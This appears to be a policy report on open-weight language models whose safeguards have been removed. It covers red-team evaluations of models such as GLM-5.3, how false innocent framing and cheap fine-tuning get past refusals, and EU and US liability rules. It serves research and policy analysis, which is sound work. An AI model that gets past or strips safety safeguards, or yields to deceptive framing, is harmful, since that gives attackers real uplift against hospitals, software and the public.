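The number of stripped models in circulation is a poor measure of the harm they do. A stripped model adds harm only when it gives someone more help in doing damage than other available tools would have. Researchers have tested what stripped models will do when asked, and others have collected cases of people using AI to hurt someone. The tests are much more informative about stripped models than the case records are.

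### Marginal risk

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in a 2024 report, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open models at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later.

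The same reasoning can separate the effect of removing safeguards from the effect of releasing the model at all. Let H₀ be the expected harm if the developer never releases the model, H₁ the harm if it does and the safeguards stay intact, and H₂ the harm if stripped copies circulate too. Then

marginal harm of the release = H₂ − H₀

part due to removal = H₂ − H₁

Suppose that 100 criminal groups attack hospitals each year, and that each has a 2 percent chance of success with existing tools, so H₀ is 2 successful attacks. The intact model raises the chance to 3 percent, so H₁ is 3. Stripped copies raise it to 3.2 percent and also attract 30 new groups, each with a 1 percent chance, so H₂ is 3.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. The release has added 1.5 successful attacks, and removal accounts for 0.5 of them, so the developer could blame the people who stripped the model for only a third of the increase.

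Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, but tests of intact and stripped models give some idea of whether H₂ is likely to be far above H₁. If a model's safeguards hardly work, removing them cannot add much harm.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a pilot test of 23 open-weight and four closed models. Two of the open ones were stripped models made by third parties, which anyone could download from mainstream sites. The organisation paid for the work itself and used prompts based on real terrorist activity, according to the launch announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress.

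The team graded nearly 2,500 answers, each to a single written question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. It measured uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond ordinary public sources, by having an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The team then graded how far the model's answer went beyond those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, it also had to consider accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer does not help.

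About a third of the answers gave usable uplift. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but then answered it in full. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or similar weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

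These grades depend on what the searches found, and a determined person might find more in a week than a search agent does in one session. In that case, the pilot overstates uplift. But real users can ask follow-up questions, so Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds. It adds that a model, unlike a search engine, can encourage a would-be attacker and correct mistakes over many conversations. No participant tried to carry out a task with a model's help, so the pilot measured the content of answers, not their effect on anyone's success.

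The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. With an average of about 92 answers per model, the true rate behind the perfect score could be a few points lower, but both figures are far above the rate for intact models. The safety gap measure multiplies compliance by knowledge. A small stripped model may comply with every request but answer many of them badly.

### What a stated purpose changes

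Tech Against Terrorism also varied the reason given for each request while keeping the technical content the same. On average, the models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. A stripped model is therefore several times as helpful as the average model to someone who openly announces an attack, but the difference is much smaller for someone willing to lie about the reason. Because these are averages over many different models, comparing each stripped model with its original would be a fairer test.

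The framing result also matters for honest users, because a chemistry student or crime novelist who truthfully explains a request may use the same words as someone who is lying, and the model cannot tell them apart. Such users can receive dangerous detail without trying to get past a safeguard, and may not notice that one has failed. A firm that retests its fine-tuned model only with openly malicious requests would miss this weakness, so it should also test requests with plausible innocent explanations.

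Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Removing safeguards can add little in those three areas because most intact models already help.

### Terrorism cases that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of real incidents. It lists over 30 publicly known plots and attacks by terrorists, extremists and other mass killers that involved practical help from AI. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals do not show whether any of the tools was a stripped model, so they are not evidence of harm from removal. They also do not establish that AI increased the number of deaths, because some of the attackers might have killed as many people without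 it.

Small Wars Journal describes a notable rise in 2025 in attackers who used AI for planning and research. It refers to "freely available AI products", a phrase that fits ordinary chatbots at least as well as stripped models. An attacker who can get an answer from a familiar chatbot by giving a false reason for asking has little need to find and install a stripped model.

Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2025) that most terrorist activity online is "quite rudimentary", giving the examples of sharing content, holding conversations and looking for bomb-making materials. Terrorists have tended to prefer cheap, simple tools, which is a reason to doubt that they will adopt advanced AI quickly. But Tech Against Terrorism expects them to adopt stripped models quickly. It considers these models cheap, simple and hard to detect,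 since they can run on private machines without an account or a log. This forecast is plausible, but the incident totals cannot confirm it.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The strongest test evidence about a single model concerns hacking. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to download on August 25, 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and had delayed releasing the weights for safety testing.

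In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from their employer, Anthropic. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript and must build the most powerful attack it can. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6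 percent. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did.

An Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards separately, in simulations, and got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco 2026) reports that two techniques that left the weights unchanged worked 64 and 92 percent of the time, while a stripped version complied every time. Removing the safeguards therefore raised the success rate by 8 percentage points over the better technique and 36 over the weaker one. The simulations did not run any code, so they measured how often the model complied, not whether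 an attack would have worked.

Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing in its first attempt to strip the model, and Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. The stripped model refused about 3 percent of one standard set of harmful requests, down from over 90 percent, and lost almost none of its ability. According to Blanco, Anthropic observed that several developers had published stripped versions within days of the release, so other users could avoid the cost of stripping the model themselves.

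None of the same techniques worked against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison favours Anthropic partly because it hosts its models and keeps the weights, so nobody outside the company can strip out the safeguards. The result reflects the protection of hosting at least as much as any difference in refusal training.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away, so it benefits if customers and governments see open models as dangerous. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips on which people run open models. The best reason to take Anthropic's main findings seriously is that testers outside the company reached similar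 ones.

### What other testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, examined Z.ai's two latest models. In September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and, according to Blanco, put it about four months behind the leading American models.

CAISI's earlier report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is more useful on safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty requests that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without an openly malicious framing. This resembles the terrorism pilot, where models also reacted more to the stated purpose than to the work itself. CAISI did not test a stripped version, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

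Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the official GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them, completed three at least once, and failed the other ten every time. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model.

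The intact models did not refuse attack tasks that came without a malicious explanation, so stripping had no refusals to remove. A penetration tester may therefore gain little from stripping GLM-5.3, and so may a criminal who describes the target as a test system. Stripping matters more for people who state their intentions plainly, and for subjects such as biology, where the intact models refuse more often. Most of the added danger in hacking comes from the release of the capable model, so the original developer's decision to release it matters more than the later stripping.

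Irregular also found that memorization can raise test scores. In a separate experiment, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code the model had memorized from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. Memorizing the original program makes a planted change easier to find, so a model would do worse on private software. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so memorization could have helped there too. It cannot explain the results on previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment.

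### The gap between open and closed models

An open release adds less risk if a criminal can already get the same help from a closed model, so closed models are part of the baseline for marginal risk. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

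The evaluation of GLM-5.2 used 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, and several longer simulated attacks. One simulation was a 32-step intrusion into a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on the intrusion it matched one released almost seven months before it.

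| Tester | Open-weight models | Estimated lag on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

In CAISI's row, the lag for GLM-5.2 runs from the February release of Claude Opus 4.6, which it matched, to its own release in June. The table measures time, and four months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. In CAISI's version of ExploitBench, which counts partial progress towards an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent later in July, according to NIST.

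AISI tested against simulated networks with no active defenders, so a completed attack does not prove that the model could break into a well-run company. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after being asked again a few times.

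The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even where an open model adds no new ability, it can let an attacker try many more times for the same money.

A short lag between closed and open models can support either side of the argument about open release. Attackers gain only a few months compared with waiting for the next closed model, but a downloaded model lacks the monitoring and account bans that closed models have. A short lag also gives defenders less time to repair the flaws already found with the best closed models. AISI regards that preparation time as one of the main reasons to measure the lag.

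### Have serious attacks followed?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued on October 6 that the warnings had not come true. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that people had feared in Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for six weeks, and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Cyberattacks of the usual kind would have become more frequent, without a sudden jump in danger.

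Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people named it "Black October". The flaws included some in PHP and in GitLab, a service for managing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument, though with some nervousness and an admission that "fine" may have been the wrong word. The disclosures are evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but a disclosed flaw is not an attack. Lambert also points out that cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before GLM-5.3.

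Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page before they installed a fix. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that skilled researchers can also find many such flaws without the newest models. This further reduces the marginal risk.

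Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, replies that criminals have to break into networks, stay there unnoticed and spread to other machines, and that a privately run AI agent could help at every stage. On this view, a capable model saves the most labour in Lambert's multi-step attack. Irregular's results give this some support because GLM-5.3 carried three attacks through several dependent stages, though only in simulations.

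The documented cases Saxe cites come from Anthropic's reports on misuse of its own products. Anthropic has also reported misuse in surveillance and conventional weapons development. According to Blanco, Lambert observes that public information attributes most known attacks to closed models. But using a closed model leaves records with a company that can investigate, unlike running a stripped model on a private computer, so closed models would account for most publicly known cases even if criminals used both kinds equally.

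The lack of known attacks means more if investigators would usually trace an attack to the model used. Suppose each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 10 percent chance of becoming publicly known as such within six weeks. The chance of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, if there had been 5 attacks, and about half a percent if there had been 50. The absence of reports up to October 6 is therefore reasonable evidence against a large wave of attacks but weak evidence against a few. It supports Lambert's claim that there was no sudden disaster better than it supports a claim that stripped models are harmless.

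Evidence from prosecutions will take longer to appear, because cases that mention AI usually concern conduct from months or years earlier. Prosecutors also need not identify the model in an indictment or say whether anyone had altered it. The assessments by Anthropic, CAISI, AISI and Irregular do not document any prosecution or real attack that investigators traced to a stripped model.

Some security writers think preparation matters more than the argument about attribution. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their own systems and those of private companies. Better defences would reduce harm from every kind of model, even when no one can prove which one an attacker used. They would do much less to stop someone who uses a model to plan a shooting.

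### No record of harm from accidental loss

Evidence that accidental loss of safeguards has injured anyone is even weaker. Neither these assessments nor the published incident totals document a case in which a person was harmed because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards. The totals could include such a case without identifying it, because they do not distinguish between models with intact, stripped and accidentally weakened safeguards.

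Victims and investigators would also have trouble recognising harm caused by the accidental loss of safeguards. Someone harmed by advice from a company's chatbot would see only the company's brand, and might assume that the original model had always behaved that way. To establish accidental loss, an investigator would have to obtain the exact version in use at the time and compare it with the original model, which may be impossible if the company has replaced that version without keeping a copy.

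## Rules for developers who release or alter a model

Investigators can rarely trace an injury back to an altered model, so the duties developers have before anyone is hurt matter a great deal. The broadest law on the subject, the European Union's AI Act, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm.

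The Act does not say exactly when someone who changes another company's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed that question in guidelines published shortly before the duties began in August 2025.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission assesses this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

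Computing here means the number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the estimate to a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

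| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold: one third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on one million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Fine-tuning on a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text, is more than enough to remove a model's refusals. A downstream developer would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, five million times as many, to cross the threshold.

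People who alter a model often do not know how much computing went into it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that those who cannot estimate the amount use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The fine-tuning in the example would need about 700,000 times as much computing to reach even the lower threshold.

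### Strippers and careless adapters under the EU rule

By this measure, people who remove a model's safeguards almost never become providers, and neither do firms that weaken a model's refusals while adapting it to their business. The European Commission intended this result for the firms. According to its *General FAQ*, the high threshold should exempt most fine-tuning and minor changes from providers' obligations. A firm that builds the adapted model into a product the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, has separate duties for the finished product.

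When someone strips a model's safeguards, the amount of computing they use is a poor guide to the danger. Anthropic removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars, while a company could spend a thousand times as much teaching a model Portuguese.

The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model is a significant change, however little computing it took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion, and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. But the Commission weakens that argument in its own FAQ, where it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

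Classifying someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider would achieve little. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, mainly to document it. Someone who removes safeguards could meet much of this requirement by describing the change and the data used, which many people who release such models already do to attract downloads.

Another exemption covers models released under free and open-source licences, but developers must still meet the copyright and training-data duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that developers lose the exemption if they charge for the model, and that it never applies to models with systemic risk. The exemption could therefore cover a hobbyist who gives away a small model stripped of its safeguards, but not a company that sells access to one.

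Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To cover the million-token example, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by five million, which would also bring in almost every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face. A rule for people who remove safeguards needs to depend on what the change does, or what the person meant it to do, instead of how much computing it took.

The original developer cannot use the one-third rule to escape its duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, whatever its size. For example, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the score on the company's own run of ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. If Z.ai has duties for the older model, they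 extend to the newer one. A different company that did the same work on a downloaded copy would have no such duties unless it passed the one-third threshold.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, a year after they took effect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, and has a reason to, because cheap fine-tuning is becoming more powerful.

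### Three state laws for the largest developers

American states have focused on the companies that train the biggest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

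New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold and reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm publication, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

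| Law | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to California's and New York's; annual independent audits from 2028 |

Most people and companies that remove a model's safeguards fall far outside these laws. Under SB 53, a person must have used the 10²⁶ operations themselves, so downloading a model that somebody else trained at that scale is not enough. Even the original training of the 8-billion-parameter model in the example used only 1/139 of that amount. Few of those who remove safeguards have $500 million in revenue either. A large bank might, but fine-tuning a chatbot for its customers does not make it a frontier developer.

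The computing threshold may also exclude some original developers of dangerous open models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token. By the same estimate, its training would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 417 trillion tokens, nearly 28 times as many as in the 8-billion-parameter example. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, but a total that high would be surprising. A law based on tested capability would be more likely to cover GLM-5.3.

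SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or breaking their own published frameworks. It does not create liability for the harm that a model causes, even for these developers. The penalty for breaking a framework could be useful because California can fine a company for skipping a test that its framework commits it to, such as testing a model with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

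### A lighter regime for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers another way to deal with people who give software away. It requires manufacturers of digital products to design them securely and repair flaws. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027.

Legislators worried that these duties would overburden the non-profit foundations that look after widely used free software, so they created a separate category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented policy on secure development and on handling flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part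 in development. Authorities can order it to correct failings but cannot fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have none of these duties.

The Act deals with flaws that let attackers into a product, so it does not govern whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. Many open-weight models would not qualify as free and open-source software anyway, because their licences restrict use. But the Act's steward category would suit the organisations behind popular fine-tuning software. Legislators could ask such an organisation to adopt a policy on preserving safeguards, include a refusal test in its software and warn users about known losses of safeguards, without threatening it with fines it could not pay. This would help many developers who would otherwise weaken safeguards through carelessness. It would do little about people who remove safeguards deliberately,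 because most of them work alone and do not want to be stewards.

### SB 1047 and responsibility for altered copies

None of these rules makes the original developer responsible for what a third party does to its model. California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

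That duty extended to "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility passed to the downstream developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what altered copies might do. The EU's one-third rule also excludes small modifications, but it does not make the original developer responsible for them.

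The bill made some allowances for open release. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. Harm did not count as critical if it came from information reasonably accessible from other public sources, which is a version of the marginal risk test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. GLM-5.3 has since provided some support for that objection. The new law, SB 53, kept a computing threshold but dropped SB 1047's duty of care. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across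 the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practices became law.

### Federal drafts in 2026

Congress has considered both approaches. In June, a draft called the Great American AI Act largely followed the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, internal governance and the security of their weights. Securing the weights offers little protection once a company publishes them, because anyone can then download them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override all three state laws.

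In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' account of the talks. Developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

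The senators had not published a text, so nobody could tell whether the duty would cover altered copies of a model. A duty on design could plausibly include making a model's safeguards harder to remove, or not publishing its weights. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled and that a bipartisan bill might not appear before the election.

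The House has a more detailed proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

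*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before each release of an advanced model, and FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

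An emergency order could make a company switch off a hosted model within hours, but for an open-weight model it could only stop the developer from offering further downloads. The inspection before release therefore matters much more for open models, and evaluators would need to test them with their safeguards removed. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

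SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This rule fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. It fits stripped models less well, because a criminal who tells a stripped model to attack a hospital intends the attack. If the sponsors want original developers to be liable in such cases, they should say so explicitly. They should also specify whether a person who strips a model becomes the developer of the stripped version.

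Another draft statute, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of that version, and therefore as responsible for the change. This avoids holding one person responsible for another's work, but the definition would cover every hobbyist and small business that adapts a model. The rule is workable only if small changes carry very light duties, such as repeating a short safety test before offering the model to the public.

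### The case for holding original developers responsible

The best argument for holding original developers responsible is that the removal of safeguards is now foreseeable. Other developers published stripped versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and stripped versions of thousands of older models also exist. A company that publishes a capable model can no longer plausibly say it expected the refusals to stay in place. It also chooses whether and when to publish, and at that point it usually knows more about the model than anyone else.

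Responsibility at that stage would apply to a decision that the law can still influence. In the earlier hospital example, release accounted for 1.5 extra successful attacks, only 0.5 of which came from stripping safeguards. A rule that applied only to people who strip safeguards would not address the original developer's decision to publish or the larger part of the harm.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, goes much further. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

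The bill would compensate victims even if they could never identify who removed the model's safeguards, provided the original developer had the money. But it distributes blame oddly. Suppose a hobbyist removes the safeguards from a covered model and a criminal uses the copy to disable a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. The original developer could owe the full amount even if it had taken every sensible precaution. The hobbyist would probably fall outside the strict liability rule, which applies only to companies that train or control frontier models, and an exemption for "tooling providers" might protect the publisher of the removal tool. The hobbyist and the publisher could still face ordinary negligence claims, since the bill leaves existing law in place.

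The bill also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, so it might not cover GLM-5.3. The five-year limit has no obvious connection to how long a model stays dangerous. A weak model may be obsolete within a year, while one with rare knowledge of pathogens could remain useful to an attacker for much longer.

### Control, research and release from abroad

The most serious objection is that open-weight developers lose control of a model on the day they release it. Ramakrishnan's criticism of strict liability for misuse applies especially here, because a careful company would pay for harm that a stranger deliberately caused, perhaps years later, when the company could no longer prevent it.

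That objection is much weaker against a duty of care that applies at the time of release. A company that will lose control of a model once it is released has more reason to take care beforehand. A court could ask whether the company tested the model without safeguards, considered what similar models already offered and filtered the most dangerous material from its training data. A company that did these things, and had good reason to publish, would not become negligent because someone later found a better way to remove the model's safeguards.

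Liability could also reduce open research, since a company that fears lawsuits may withhold its weights. The Future of Life Institute would exempt universities, but the exemption would do little to help researchers who had no new models to study. Open models have defensive uses too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models, after the guardrails on leading American models had stopped them from helping. A duty covering only the most capable models would preserve most of this work, including research on smaller models.

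An American law might simply push users towards foreign models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and urges the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for open-weight developers. This could be sensible if a company had to test its model properly and disclose the results to qualify. Without those conditions, the protection would remove one of the few reasons developers have to be careful.

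Foreign release is also hard to control at the border. A US court could order an American host to delete a file, but people could still download it from a site in another country. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

The argument from foreign competition, however, holds only if somebody else is ready to publish an equally capable model. That is often true of an average model, but it cannot be true of whichever open model is the most dangerous so far. If that model's developer delays its release, the capability stays out of public hands for a while.

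### What the companies say and do

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models. According to Slater's summary, they argued that such models widen access, strengthen competition, give customers more control and contribute to security. They asked policymakers to address genuine risks through targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions. A duty to test a few very capable models before release would fit that request, but strict liability for every altered copy probably would not.

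The letter was a response to the Trump administration, which was considering a ban or limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to forbid everything that makes open models worthwhile.

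Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, which rents out computing power, all have a commercial interest in the dispute, so neither side's position is good evidence about how dangerous open models are.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high severity. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

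The delay shows that a leading Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a model even when no American law requires it. It did little for the safeguards, which Anthropic got past in most attempts once the weights were public. The early access probably did more good, because a flaw that a partner finds and fixes stays fixed even if someone later removes the model's refusals. But two weeks is a short time for this, since companies often need longer to fix a serious flaw and get customers to install the update.

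OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict access to the models most capable of building attacks by requiring organisations to register before using them. An open-weight developer can only restrict access temporarily. In response to GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with the skills to build attacks would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Earlier results had looked more reassuring. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. In Anthropic's tests, published after the model's August release, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete browser attack in about one attempt in eight. The tests were not identical, but the results suggest that each major release needs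 its own assessment and that legislators should not base a lasting rule on one month's best open model.

### Testing and publishing how removable safeguards are

Legislators could require original developers to measure how easily others can remove a model's safeguards and to publish the results. SB 1047 contained an early version of this idea, requiring a developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta declined to sign, also asks signatories to make safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss has shown that a large company can make such measurements.

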